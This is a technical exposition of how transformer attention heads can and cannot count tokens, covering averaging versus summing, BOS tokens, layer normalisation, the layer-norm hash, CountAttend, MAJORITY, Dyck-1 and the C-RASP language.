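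Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that repeating the whole input leaves an average unchanged. The argument applies to any softmax head, uniform or not. Without positional information, the two copies of a token have the same score, so the numerator and denominator of the average both double. Without a mask, the same is true in every later layer, so adding layers does not help. The network can compute what fraction of the tokens are a's, but it cannot distinguish 2 out of 4 from 4 out of 8. To do that, it needs another source of information about the length, such as a BOS token that occurs only once.

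No other fixed value matrix would solve the problem, because a count can grow without limit, while an average cannot exceed the largest value, which in this example is 4. Yang and colleagues cite a more general theorem that if the positional encodings are bounded, everything a standard transformer computes is also bounded, however many layers it has. Constructions therefore often leave a count C as C/n, or as C/i under a causal mask.

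The difficulty comes from the softmax's division. Linear attention that uses the scores themselves as weights doesn't divide, so every `a` adds the same vector to the result. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) prove in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* that a single layer of this kind counts exactly at every length with the same parameters.

Under a causal mask, a fixed factor is wrong at most positions even if every text has the right length. Position i reads i tokens, so it returns N/i times the number of a's so far. For `a b a c` and N = 4:

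| Position | Token | a's so far | Fraction of a | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | b | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | a | 2 | 0.667 | 2.67 |
| 4 | c | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

Only position 4 is correct. The error is largest at the first token. With N = 1,000, a text that starts with "a" gets a count of 1,000 there instead of 1. This rarely matters to a classifier that reads only the last position of fixed-length texts, but a language model predicts at every position, so it would usually be using a wrong count.

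### When papers leave out the factor

Papers sometimes write the output of a uniform head as a sum without mentioning any of this. Yehudai and colleagues describe a network that has to report how often the last token occurs in the text. It uses one-hot vectors and a head with zero query and key matrices, and they give the head's output as

h = e_1 + … + e_n

where e_j is the one-hot vector of token j. By their own definition of attention, which includes the softmax, the output is this sum divided by n, and their appendix says plainly that attention layers average rather than sum.

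The theorem still holds because it establishes only that a suitable network exists for each length n, and that network can include the missing factor. But the formula does not mean that one set of matrices produces the histogram at every length.

Yang and colleagues set a stricter standard for constructions that depend on length, requiring a network built for a maximum length N to work on every text of up to N tokens. A uniform head with the factor N doesn't meet this standard, because its sum is correct only for texts of exactly N tokens.

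### Head width and the number of heads needed

Theoretical constructions often let a head's value vectors be as wide as the token vectors. In practice, a model with H heads per layer and token vectors of width d usually gives each head d/H value coordinates, as Ennadir and colleagues explain. For example, the baseline model in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) has token vectors of width 768 and 12 heads per layer, so each head has 64 value coordinates.

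W_V then has 64 rows and 768 columns, so the product W_O W_V has rank at most 64, and the head can output at most 64 independent features of the mean. This is plenty for counting a few kinds of token, but W_V cannot equal I. To average the whole vector, all 12 heads must attend uniformly and each must copy a different block of 64 coordinates, which leaves no head in that layer for anything else. If tokens are one-hot and each coordinate holds one kind, a histogram of 200 kinds takes four heads.

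To store the result, Alberti and colleagues also reserve as many blank coordinates as there are features to sum, so keeping both the features and their sum takes twice as many coordinates as keeping the features alone. A trained model's token vectors may have no blank coordinates.

### The token's own vector

The token's own vector remains useful when it and the head's result occupy separate coordinates. In the task from Yehudai and colleagues, the existing vector identifies the last token and the head's result contains the counts, and a feed-forward layer picks out the right one. One way to do this is to compute

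max(0, h_1 − N(1 − x_1)) + … + max(0, h_d − N(1 − x_d))

where h is the histogram and x is the last token's one-hot vector. Every count except the last token's has N subtracted from it, so it becomes zero or negative and drops out. For `a b a c`, h is (2, 1, 1) and x is (0, 0, 1). The three terms are 0, 0 and 1, and c does occur once.

If the sum is added to the same coordinates that hold the token's vector, the network can lose information. For example, with a vocabulary of only a and b, the four-token text `b a b a` has the histogram (2, 2), and adding the vector of its last token gives (3, 2). The text `a a a b` has the histogram (3, 1), and adding the vector of its last token also gives (3, 2). The last token occurs twice in the first text and once in the second, but no later layer can use this vector to tell the two cases apart.

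Rescaling causes this problem. With the plain mean, the two vectors would be (1.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 1.25). The only coordinate above 1 would always be the token's own, so a later layer could identify the token, subtract its vector and recover the fractions.

If a construction doesn't need the token's own vector, a feed-forward layer can erase it from the separate coordinates that hold it. Yang and colleagues use the identity max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x to have the layer compute −x. Adding this to the existing x leaves zero.

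### Layer normalisation can remove the scale

Layer normalisation scales every vector to a standard size, so multiplying the whole vector by N beforehand has almost no effect. If a model normalises a head's output separately, the mean and the sum become practically identical.

Usually the token's own vector is present alongside the attention output, and the factor then changes their relative size. At the last position of `a b a c`, the combined vector is (0, 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25) with the mean and (0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1) with the sum. The first three coordinates identify the token as c. After normalisation, the third coordinate exceeds the first two by 2.91 with the mean and by 1.46 with the sum. In a text of 1,000 tokens with the same proportions, the difference is still 2.91 with the mean but only 0.005 with the sum, because the counts in the last three coordinates are much larger than the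 1 that identifies the token.

When normalisation is applied before each layer, as it usually is today, the sum keeps its size in the original vector, but every later layer receives a rescaled copy. A factor in the next layer's matrices is applied after this rescaling, so it no longer has the same effect as a factor in W_V.

The normalisation before the head also changes the input to W_V. With four coordinates, the vector of a, (1, 0, 0, 0), becomes (1.732, −0.577, −0.577, −0.577). The row (1 0 0 0) no longer gives 1 for a and 0 for the rest, but 0.433 × (1 0 0 −1) does, because subtracting the blank coordinate removes the shift. This works because normalisation rescales all one-hot vectors by the same factor, which is not generally true of learned token vectors.

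Shaffy and colleagues measured how much longer trainable vectors must be for counting when normalisation follows the attention head. They studied one softmax head that has to count a chosen token in any text of up to L tokens, followed by a single vector that reads off the count. The head handles texts of different lengths by giving a boundary token much more weight than the others. For the rounded count to be correct at a fixed model width, the length of the longest trainable vector must grow in proportion to L without normalisation and to L^1.5 with it. The growth is faster with normalisation because it discards the magnitude that carries the count, so the read-out vector alone has to restore the scale.

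Layer normalisation usually includes a learned gain, which multiplies each coordinate by a constant after normalising. With a gain, the weights needed for counting grow only as L^0.75, because the gain and the read-out vector each supply part of the scaling. Counting then needs smaller weights with normalisation than without it. Normalisation cancels the softmax's denominator and replaces it with a division that distorts the spacing between counts less. For L = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the required weight sizes are 10,000 without normalisation, 1,000,000 with plain normalisation and 1,000 with a gain.

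Their training experiments matched the first two growth rates closely. Models trained with a gain counted at least ten times as far as the others when the limit on vector length was 100 or more. However, their range grew more slowly with that limit than the theory allows, and at the largest limits the optimiser failed to find solutions that the proof guarantees exist. Shaffy and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Ouellette and colleagues, in which a small network without softmax averaging or layer normalisation counted correctly on inputs larger than those in its training data.

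## Recovering a count when the sequence length varies

To count tokens in texts of any length, a network needs some quantity that changes with the length, but a plain average stays the same when the text is repeated.

### Which models duplication affects

*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proves that a transformer without positional encodings produces exactly the same output for any two texts with the same proportions of tokens, however many layers it has. The proof covers a whole transformer, with an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the answer. It applies to softmax, average-hard attention and any other rule that divides each token's weight by the total.

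Such a model cannot decide whether a text contains an even number of a's, because it cannot distinguish `a b`, which has one, from `a a b b`, which has two. It can still decide whether there are more a's than b's, since that depends only on the proportions. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) gives the same argument for attention without positional encodings or a causal mask, using the texts 10 and 1100.

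Yehudai and colleagues state their duplication argument for a single layer. It also holds for a single layer with a causal mask if the answer comes from the last position, which can attend to the whole text. With two or more masked layers, it holds only for some texts. Suppose the first layer computes the fraction of a's up to each position, and the second averages those fractions. For `a b`, the fractions are 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75. For `a b a b`, they are 1, 0.5, 0.667 and 0.5, which average 0.667, so the model can distinguish the two texts.

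But a causal mask does not help if the text repeats a single token. Every position starts with the same vector, and an average of identical vectors is that same vector, whatever the attention weights are. The feed-forward layer then changes all positions in the same way, so they are still identical in the next layer. Without a BOS token, `a a` and `a a a a` therefore produce the same vector at every position in a given layer. Rotary encodings and ALiBi make no difference, because they change only the attention weights.

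| Model without BOS or positions in the token vectors | `a b` and `a b a b` | `a a` and `a a a a` |
|---|---|---|
| No mask, any number of layers | same | same |
| Causal mask, one layer, last position | same | same |
| Causal mask, two or more layers, last position | can differ | same |

Some researchers have suggested that a causal mask provides position information because the model could count the tokens before each one. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) objects that this only raises the question of whether transformers can count. In a text that repeats one token, the mask provides no information about position.

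### Adding a token that occurs once

A BOS token solves the problem because it still appears only once when the text is duplicated. Suppose a uniform head has value 1 on BOS and 0 on every other token. If n ordinary tokens follow BOS, the head averages n + 1 values that sum to 1, so it returns 1/(n + 1). Under a causal mask, it returns 1/(i + 1) after i ordinary tokens, as Yang and colleagues note.

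The same head can also average the a's. With one row of W_V for BOS and another for a, its two results after i tokens are 1/(i + 1) and C/(i + 1), where C is the number of a's so far. Their quotient is C. For `a b a c` after a BOS token:

| Ordinary tokens read | Share of BOS | Share of a | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |

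The quotient is correct at every position and for every sequence length, without changing the matrices. The BOS trick requires only one special token and one extra value coordinate, but the network still has to divide, which is the difficult part.

Any other token that occurs exactly once would work. Yehudai and colleagues mention a positional encoding that marks only the last token. Yang and colleagues describe how a model with a causal mask can compute a marker if the token vectors contain a coordinate that alternates between −1 and 1. A uniform head with value matrix −I returns 1 at position 1 and at most 1/3 at every later position. The next feed-forward layer can compute max(0, (3x − 1)/2), which is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. A second uniform head averages this marker and returns 1/i at position i.

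Some recent models add a learned term to the softmax denominator. In a head that attends uniformly, this term's share of the weight shrinks as the text grows, so it also provides information about length.

### Why division is difficult

A feed-forward layer's only non-linear step replaces negative numbers with zero, so its output as a function of a single number x is made of straight segments joined end to end. Each hidden unit adds at most one join. The function 1/x is curved, so the layer can only approximate it.

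Suppose the layer receives x = 1/k and has to return k to within 1/2, for every whole number k from 1 to n. The inputs 1/n and 1/(n − 1) are only 1/(n(n − 1)) apart, but their outputs must differ by about 1. For n = 1,000, the layer's output needs a slope of about −1,000,000 between those two inputs.

One straight line can cover several counts. The line through the correct points for two counts p and q, with p smaller than q, lies above the curve by at most

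(√q − √p)²

Lowering the line by 1/2 keeps every error within 1/2 as long as √q − √p is at most 1. The joins can therefore be at about 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which takes about √n pieces. Much longer pieces would cause errors above 1/2, so the layer's width must grow at least in proportion to √n, or about 10 hidden units for n = 100 and 100 for n = 10,000.

Yehudai and colleagues state a stronger result, that the width must grow in proportion to n. Their proof relies on the claim that no straight piece can cover the four counts from k − 3 to k. But for the counts 97 to 100, the line through the end points is never more than 0.023 above the curve, so one piece is more than accurate enough. Their reasoning supports growth only in proportion to √n. Their construction uses four hidden units for each possible count, which works but is wider than necessary.

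These estimates apply to a feed-forward layer with one hidden layer, the usual kind in a transformer. Deeper networks can produce many more straight pieces with the same number of units. But no fixed network of this kind can recover k from 1/k for every k, because its output is bounded for inputs between 0 and 1, while k can be arbitrarily large.

Inverting the share of BOS gives n + 1, and the network must then multiply this by the share of a. The product of two changing quantities is not piecewise linear either. Yang and colleagues approximate it with GELU, a smooth activation function g that many models use in place of max(0, x):

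√(π/2) × (g(x + y) − g(x) − g(y)) ≈ xy

The error bound is (|x| + |y|)³/4, so the formula is accurate only for small numbers. The network can multiply both inputs by a small factor s and divide the result by s², which multiplies the error bound by s. To multiply 101 by 0.5 with a guaranteed error below 0.3, s must be about one millionth, which makes the output weights exceed a trillion.

### Making the length matter less

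If BOS receives almost all the weight, the denominator hardly changes with the number of other tokens, and the network doesn't need to divide. Shaffy and colleagues use this idea. Let BOS have γ times the weight of any other token, which takes a score that is higher by log γ. If the value is γ for each a and 0 for everything else, the head returns

γC/(n + γ)

This is less than the true count C by Cn/(n + γ). For texts of up to L tokens, the error is therefore at most L²/(L + γ), and γ = 2L² keeps it below 1/2.

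For L = 100, γ is 20,000, so the BOS score must be 9.9 higher than the other scores. A text of 100 tokens with 50 a's gives 49.75, and a text of only 50 a's gives 49.88. Both round to 50. A uniform head without BOS would return 0.5 for the first text and 1 for the second.

The construction still needs a maximum length, because a fixed γ eventually becomes too small. Shaffy and colleagues prove that γ must grow in proportion to L² for rounding to work, and that no finite γ makes the result exact before rounding. When they trained such models with gradient descent, γ grew slowly, and most models came close to correct rounding without reaching it.

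Layer normalisation before the head can limit how large γ grows. In this model, the query and key matrices are fixed as identity matrices, so the scores depend only on the token vectors. Normalisation without a learned gain fixes the length of those vectors. This limits γ to exp(2√d), and the longest text in which the model can count tokens to a multiple of exp(√d), which is about 55 for d = 16. A learned gain or learned query and key matrices remove this limit.

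### Comparing instead of dividing

Many tasks only require comparing counts. The fractions C_a/n and C_b/n have the same denominator, so comparing them is enough to show which token is more common, as in C-RASP.

With a BOS token, a network can also compare a count with a fixed number. To test whether a text has at least two a's, a uniform head can use the value 1 for a, −1 for BOS and 0 for other tokens. It returns

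x = (C − 1)/(n + 1)

which is positive exactly when C is 2 or more. For `a b a c`, x is 0.2.

Turning the sign into a clear yes or no takes more care. The smallest positive value of x is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks as the text grows. A feed-forward layer can compute

(max(0, x) − max(0, x − ε))/ε

which is 0 if x is zero or negative and 1 if x is at least ε. Between 0 and ε, the result is a fraction. With ε = 0.01, the test is reliable only up to n = 99.

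Yang and colleagues also give a version in which ε is an input. The network can set ε to the share of BOS, 1/(n + 1), and compute max(0, x) − max(0, x − ε) without dividing by ε. The result is 0 for no and 1/(n + 1) for yes, so the same weights work for every length. Later layers must then work with this small number as the value for yes. Layer normalisation can enlarge it if the network first represents no and yes as negative and positive numbers of the same small magnitude. Because normalisation acts on the whole vector, every other coordinate must also have that magnitude.

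A similar test for equality can recover the count itself. Write x_k for (C − k)/(n + 1). The expression

max(0, x_(k−1)) − 2 max(0, x_k) + max(0, x_(k+1))

is 1/(n + 1) if C = k and 0 for every other whole number. The network can compute it for each k from 0 to some limit K and choose the k with the largest result. For `a b a c`, the result is 0.2 for k = 2 and 0 for the others. Neighbouring tests use the same hidden units, so K + 3 units are enough. In exact arithmetic, the network then counts correctly in texts of any length, as long as the count does not exceed K.

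This method treats counting as classification, with a separate output for each possible answer, much as language models choose their next token. Shaffy and colleagues prove that a softmax head with a classifier can count exactly up to any chosen L without longer weight vectors. The classifier only has to tell neighbouring counts apart, without restoring the equal spacing between them that a single numerical output needs.

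The classifier instead needs one output vector per count, so its storage grows in proportion to L. The gap between its best and second-best scores also becomes very small as L grows. In the reported training runs with normalisation after the head, the smallest gap fell from about 0.001 for L = 100 to 0.000001 for L = 1,000.

### The layer-norm hash

Layer normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the input, which a feed-forward layer cannot do exactly. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) uses this to represent a number x by a vector that doesn't depend on the length of the text. The construction, called the layer-norm hash, normalises the vector

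(x, 1, −x, −1)

The coordinates add up to zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing, and normalisation only divides by the standard deviation. If the network has only x/i and 1/i, it can normalise (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) instead. Both the vector and its standard deviation are i times smaller, so the result is the same.

For example, suppose x = 3 and i = 10, so that the network has 0.3 and 0.1:

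| Vector | Standard deviation | Normalised vector |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, −3, −1) | 2.236 | (1.342, 0.447, −1.342, −0.447) |
| (0.3, 0.1, −0.3, −0.1) | 0.2236 | (1.342, 0.447, −1.342, −0.447) |

A uniform head with a BOS token supplies such a pair, C/(n + 1) and 1/(n + 1). The hash of two quantities u and v depends only on u/v if v is positive, so three a's produce the same hash in a text of 9 tokens as in one of 9,000. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) points out that swapping the coordinates turns the hash of v into the hash of 1/v, so inversion needs no hidden units.

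Recovering the count 3 from its hash, 1.342 and 0.447, would take another division, but many constructions only need to check whether two numbers are equal. The dot product of two hashes is largest exactly when the original numbers are equal. An attention head can therefore find the position with a given number by using the hashed number as its query and the hashed positions as its keys. Yang and colleagues describe how theorists use this lookup to simulate the memory of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer.

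Large numbers have almost identical hashes. If hashes have length 1, the dot product of the hashes of 1 and 2 is 0.949, already close to the maximum of 1. For different whole numbers up to T, *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* guarantees only that the dot product is below 1 by at least

1/(4(T² + 1)²)

which is 0.0000000025 for T = 100. Average-hard attention can use any gap, however small. A softmax needs the scores multiplied by an enormous factor before it can separate such close matches.

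The construction also requires two changes to standard layer normalisation. Yang and colleagues note that it acts on the whole token vector, so the other coordinates affect the scale, possibly by a different amount at each position. They add a matrix before the normalisation that sets the irrelevant coordinates to zero. They also leave out the small constant that real implementations add to the variance to prevent division by zero. With that constant set to 0.00001, a common value, the hash of 3 computed from 3/1,000 and 1/1,000 is 58% of its proper length.

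### Positional encodings that contain the length

A model can also get information about length directly from its positional encoding. If the encoding at position i contains 1/i, the model does not need the BOS head to supply that value. The prefix mean gives C/i, and the layer-norm hash or a comparison can then use C/i and 1/i together. The encoding is bounded and does not depend on the text after position i.

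Other constructions use i/n. A uniform head without a mask can extract the length from it, because the average of 1/n, 2/n, …, n/n is

(n + 1)/(2n) = 1/2 + 1/(2n)

Doubling this average and subtracting 1 gives 1/n. For four tokens, the average is 0.625 and the result is 0.25. However, the encoding requires the length in advance. When a model writes from left to right, the final length isn't yet determined, and each new token would change the encodings of all earlier ones.

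An encoding that contains the position i itself gives the length n directly at the last position, but the network then has to multiply n by C/n, and the encoding grows without limit. Learned positional vectors avoid large numbers but exist only for a fixed number of positions. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* describes both kinds, including a scheme that reserves one coordinate of the token vector for a number representing the position.

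Models that use only rotary encodings, or no positional encodings, do not have 1/i or i/n in their token vectors, so they need a BOS token or something equivalent to obtain these values.

### CountAttend: attending only to copies

All the methods so far average over the whole text. Yehudai and colleagues describe an alternative, CountAttend, for counting how often the last token occurs. The last token attends only to its c occurrences, including itself, and each gets weight 1/c. A positional marker gives the last token the value 1 and all others the value 0, so the head returns 1/c. A feed-forward layer then inverts this to recover c.

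The total length no longer matters, because the other tokens have almost no weight. But the softmax cannot give them exactly zero. If copies have a score of T and all other tokens have a score of 0, the head returns

1/(c + (n − c) exp(−T))

For `a b a c a`, n is 5 and c is 3. With T = log 10 (about 2.3), the head returns 1/3.2. Inverting this gives 3.2, which rounds to 3. In general, T = log(2n) keeps the error below 1/2, so the scores must grow slowly with the length.

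CountAttend works with token vectors that have few coordinates. A histogram needs a separate coordinate for every kind of token, while CountAttend only needs different tokens to have clearly different vectors. If each vector has length 1 and the dot products between different tokens' vectors are at most J, the condition becomes T ≥ log(2n)/(1 − J). Random vectors satisfy this with a width that grows only logarithmically with vocabulary size. But the head counts only occurrences of the token at its own position, and it still depends on the inversion.

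A BOS token can replace the marker. If BOS has the same score as the copies, its weight is 1/(c + 1). Under a causal mask, this works at every position, while a marker on the last token works only at the end.

Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, found a similar mechanism in trained models. Their one-layer models had to report how often each token occurred in a sequence of 10, drawn from a vocabulary of 32. One softmax model with BOS reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention weight on BOS varied with the count. When they changed how much of the BOS vector went into the feed-forward layer, the predicted count changed accordingly, almost regardless of which other tokens were present.

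They also prove that one hidden unit is enough for this method when the vectors are wide enough to keep all kinds of token separate. This is consistent with the estimate of √n units for inversion, because their model has a separate output for each count instead of computing c as a number.

Without BOS, the softmax models came close to 100% only with at least 32 coordinates and 32 hidden units, one for each kind of token. Behrens and colleagues explain that the model cannot use a coordinate shared by all tokens as a counter, because the weights add to 1 and the coordinate always averages to the same value. So the feed-forward layer has to recognise each kind of token separately. This works because every sequence in the experiment has the same length, so the fractions determine the counts.

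### Attention that sums directly

The division disappears if a head uses its scores as weights without normalising them, as linear attention does:

h_i = s_i1 v_1 + s_i2 v_2 + … + s_in v_n

If every score is 1, the head returns the sum of the values. The query and key matrices can't be zero, because zero scores would make the result zero. They can produce scores of 1 if each token vector has a coordinate that is always 1, which they copy into the queries and keys. For one-hot tokens, the head then returns (2, 1, 1) for `a b a c` and (4, 2, 2) when the text is repeated. With a causal mask, it returns the exact counts up to each position.

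A linear version of CountAttend returns c without any inversion. If the score is 1 for a copy of the current token and 0 for any other token, the weights add up to c.

However, some versions of linear attention divide by a count, so they return an average instead of a sum when the scores are equal. Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, study a common theoretical version that divides the total by the number of examples. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) divides linear weights by a token count in some of its models, as a simple substitute for softmax normalisation.

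Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023) tested the effect of normalisation on a counting task in *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*. Each model received a grid of coloured cells, one token per cell, and had to output, for each cell, the number of cells in the grid with that colour. For background cells, the correct output was always 0. The authors trained one-layer models on grids from 1×1 to 6×6 and tested them on larger ones.

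| Model | 6×6 | 10×10 | 12×12 | 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax and layer normalisation | 32.5% | 25.4% | 27.4% | 30.8% |
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No softmax, normalisation after attention | 99.97% | 80.9% | 46.0% | 33.8% |
| No softmax, normalisation after the feed-forward part | 97.5% | 40.5% | 28.0% | 34.1% |

The model with neither operation also reached perfect accuracy on 100×100 grids. It learned to give each cell of the same colour a weight of about 0.23 and the other cells almost no weight. A linear layer could then recover the count by dividing by 0.23, whatever the size of the grid. With a softmax, the weights of the matching cells would have added up to 1 for any count.

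With layer normalisation restored, the model failed in a different way. It learned to produce vectors with a standard deviation of about 0.001, so normalisation multiplied them by a nearly constant factor. On larger grids the standard deviation changed, and the predictions were wrong.

Ouellette and colleagues concluded that softmax makes it impossible to learn to count all the tokens in parallel. Their experiment does not establish this, because they did not test softmax without layer normalisation and the standard model's feed-forward part also differed from that of the other models. As they describe the task, the input contained no special token that occurs once, so duplication alone could explain the failure.

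Later work supports a narrower conclusion. Behrens and colleagues trained softmax models that learned to count with a BOS token or a wide enough feed-forward layer, but only at a fixed length. Shaffy and colleagues show that a softmax head can count up to any chosen maximum if the BOS token is heavily weighted, and that layer normalisation can even help if it has a learned gain.

Removing normalisation makes the size of the output depend on the length of the text. If a 10-token text and a 1,000-token text have the same proportions of each token, the sum is 100 times larger for the longer one. The gradient for a vector applied to this sum grows in proportion, so long texts can dominate training. Ouellette and colleagues acknowledge that normalisation smooths gradients and helps training to converge, especially in deep networks, and their own successful model had only one layer. Richter and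 Wattenhofer replaced softmax with another form of normalisation, and their networks trained well over a wider range of settings.

Softmax also reduces interference between similar token vectors. Suppose different tokens have a dot product of 0.1, and a text contains 100 tokens that do not match the current one. In linear attention, the non-matching tokens add 10 to the count. In CountAttend, a score of T = 5.9 for exact matches reduces their total contribution to about 0.5, and a slightly higher score reduces it further.

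Behrens and colleagues give a construction for unnormalised attention that uses one hidden unit. For 32 kinds of token and sequences of 10 tokens, it needs at least 30 coordinates. With softmax and a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, fewer than 10 are enough.

ReLU attention, which uses max(0, s_ij) as the weight, can remove this interference without a softmax. If the head subtracts 0.5 from every score, matching tokens get a weight of 0.5 and the others get zero, so doubling the values gives the exact count. This works only if every overlap is at most 0.5, and the output still grows with the count.

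## What networks of averaging heads can and cannot compute

A uniform head returns weighted sums of the proportions of tokens in a text. Feed-forward layers can test these sums and write the results into each position's vector, and heads in the next layer can average those results. With enough layers, such networks can compare counts and check that brackets match or that tokens follow some kinds of order. They can also look up an item in a list, but their size must grow almost in proportion to the list, because a uniform head's weights do not depend on the query.

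### MAJORITY in one layer

MAJORITY is the task of deciding whether a text of 1s and 0s contains more 1s than 0s. One uniform head is enough. Each token's vector has three coordinates, (1, 0, 0) for `1` and (0, 1, 0) for `0`, with the third left blank for the result. The head's matrices are

W_Q = 0, W_K = 0, W_V = (1 −1 0)

and W_O writes the result into the third coordinate. Every `1` then has the value +1 and every `0` has the value −1. For a text with C_1 ones and C_0 zeros, the head returns

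h = (C_1 − C_0)/n

Since n is positive, h is positive exactly when the ones outnumber the zeros. The network accepts the text if the third coordinate at the last position is positive. Yang and colleagues call this an extremely common way to turn a transformer into a yes-or-no classifier.

| Text | C_1 − C_0 | h | More 1s than 0s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `1 0 1 1 0` | 1 | 0.2 | yes |
| `1 0 0 1` | 0 | 0 | no |
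| `0 0 1` | −1 | −0.333 | no |
| `1 0` repeated 500 times, then `1` | 1 | 0.001 | yes |

The same matrices work at every length. Under a causal mask, each position also gives the correct answer for the text up to that point. Changing the values changes the proportion being tested. With +1 for `1` and −2 for `0`, for example, the result is positive when more than two thirds of the tokens are ones. Training can also find a solution. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32, and the models still solved MAJORITY at size 256.

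### Attention to a single token is not enough

Unique-hard attention always selects a single token, so it cannot average. A head that scores every `1` above every `0` can still detect whether the text contains a `1`, but its result is the same for one `1` as for fifty.

Adding more heads and layers does not let transformers with unique-hard attention compute MAJORITY. Altabaa and colleagues review the proof. In 2022, Hao, Angluin and Frank showed that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can simulate any unmasked transformer of this kind. As the text gets longer, the number of gates grows only polynomially, and the number of steps from input to output stays constant. Researchers had already proved in the early 1980s that such circuits cannot compute MAJORITY. With a causal mask, unique-hard transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, a class of patterns about the order of tokens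 that also excludes MAJORITY.

Average-hard attention does not have this limitation, and the construction above works for it without any change.

### Why one unmasked head cannot detect order

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so a uniform head without a mask returns the same mean, (0.333, 0.667), at every position of `a b b`, `b a b` and `b b a`.

Adding positional encodings to the token vectors is not enough to fix this. If the vector at position j is e_j + p_j, where e_j identifies the token and p_j the position, the head returns

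(e_1 + … + e_n)/n + (p_1 + … + p_n)/n

The second part is the same for every arrangement of the tokens. An earlier feed-forward layer can help by combining token and position into a new feature, such as "an `a` at position 1". The average of that feature is 1/n if the text starts with `a` and 0 otherwise.

Without positional information, further unmasked layers don't help either. After the first layer, each vector depends only on its own token and on a mean that all positions share. If two tokens swap places, their vectors swap too, so the next mean is the same.

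As with duplicated texts, a causal mask helps only from the second layer on, because the first layer averages the whole text at the last position. The texts `( ) ( )` and `) ( ( )` have the same proportions and the same last token, so one masked uniform layer produces the same vector there for both. However, their prefix means differ earlier in the text, and a second layer can use that difference.

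### Dyck-1 in two layers

Dyck-1 is the set of texts with one kind of bracket in which every bracket has a partner. `( ( ) )` belongs to it and `( ) ) (` does not. A text is in Dyck-1 if it meets two conditions:

- no prefix has more closing than opening brackets
- the whole text has equal numbers of both

Yang and colleagues describe a two-layer construction for this language, based on 2020 work by Bhattamishra and colleagues. Each token's vector is (o, 0, 0, 0), where o is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. Both layers use a causal mask and have query and key matrices of all zeros, and the network has no layer normalisation.

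The first head averages o and writes the result into the second coordinate. If B_i is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets up to position i, the result is B_i/i. The feed-forward layer then computes an error

E_i = max(0, −B_i/i)

which is positive only where the closing brackets are ahead, and writes it into the third coordinate. The second layer's head averages these errors and writes the result, t_i, into the fourth. For `( ) ) (`:

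| Position | Bracket | B_i | B_i/i | E_i | t_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | ) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | ) | −1 | −0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 4 | ( | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

At the last position, B_i/i is 0, so the totals are equal. But t_i is 0.083, so a violation occurred somewhere and the text is not in Dyck-1. The errors cannot cancel out, because none of them is negative. For `( ( ) )`, the prefix means are 1, 1, 0.333 and 0. None is negative, so t_i is 0 and the text passes both tests.

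The second layer is necessary even when attention is not uniform. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that a single-layer transformer cannot recognise Dyck languages at every input length unless its size grows at least in proportion to that length.

The construction relies on an outside observer to check whether two numbers are exactly zero. To output 0 or 1 itself, the network needs a threshold below the smallest possible nonzero error. For n brackets, this is 1/n for the final balance and can be as small as 1/n² for the average error, which is one millionth for 1,000 brackets. A fixed threshold therefore works only up to some maximum length.

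### C-RASP, a language for counting

C-RASP programs avoid this limit by scaling their comparisons with the length of the text. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) introduced C-RASP as a variant of RASP, an earlier programming language for transformers. Unlike RASP, C-RASP compiles exactly into softmax transformers for inputs of any length.

A program is a list of variables, each with a value at every position i. Some variables are true or false, and others are whole numbers.

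| Type | Operation | Value at position i |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | Q_a(i) | whether the token is `a` |
| True or false | not P(i); P(i) and R(i) | ordinary logic |
| True or false | C(i) ≤ D(i) | comparison of two counts |
| Whole number | #[j ≤ i] P(j) | number of positions up to i where P is true |
| Whole number | C(i) + D(i); C(i) − D(i); 1 | arithmetic |

The original definition also includes conditionals, minimums and maximums, but the other operations can replace them. A program accepts a text if its last variable is true at the last position.

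The Dyck-1 program uses the counting operation three times:

| Program line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| O(i) = #[j ≤ i] Q_open(j) | opening brackets so far |
| C(i) = #[j ≤ i] Q_close(j) | closing brackets so far |
| V(i): O(i) < C(i) | a violation at this position |
| N(i) = #[j ≤ i] V(j) | violations so far |
| D(i): N(i) = 0 and O(i) = C(i) | the text so far is in Dyck-1 |

Programs can check order in the same way. To recognise texts made of a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's, a program counts the a's with no b or c before them and the b's with no c before them. If these two counts equal the total numbers of a's and b's, the order is right. The program then compares the three totals.

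### From program to attention heads

Yang and Chiang compile a program by giving each variable two coordinates, which always hold opposite numbers. True is (−1, 1) and false is (1, −1). A count C at position i is (−C/(i + 1), C/(i + 1)). The denominator is i + 1 because a BOS token precedes the text. As in the layer-norm hash, the opposite numbers ensure that normalisation only rescales the vector.

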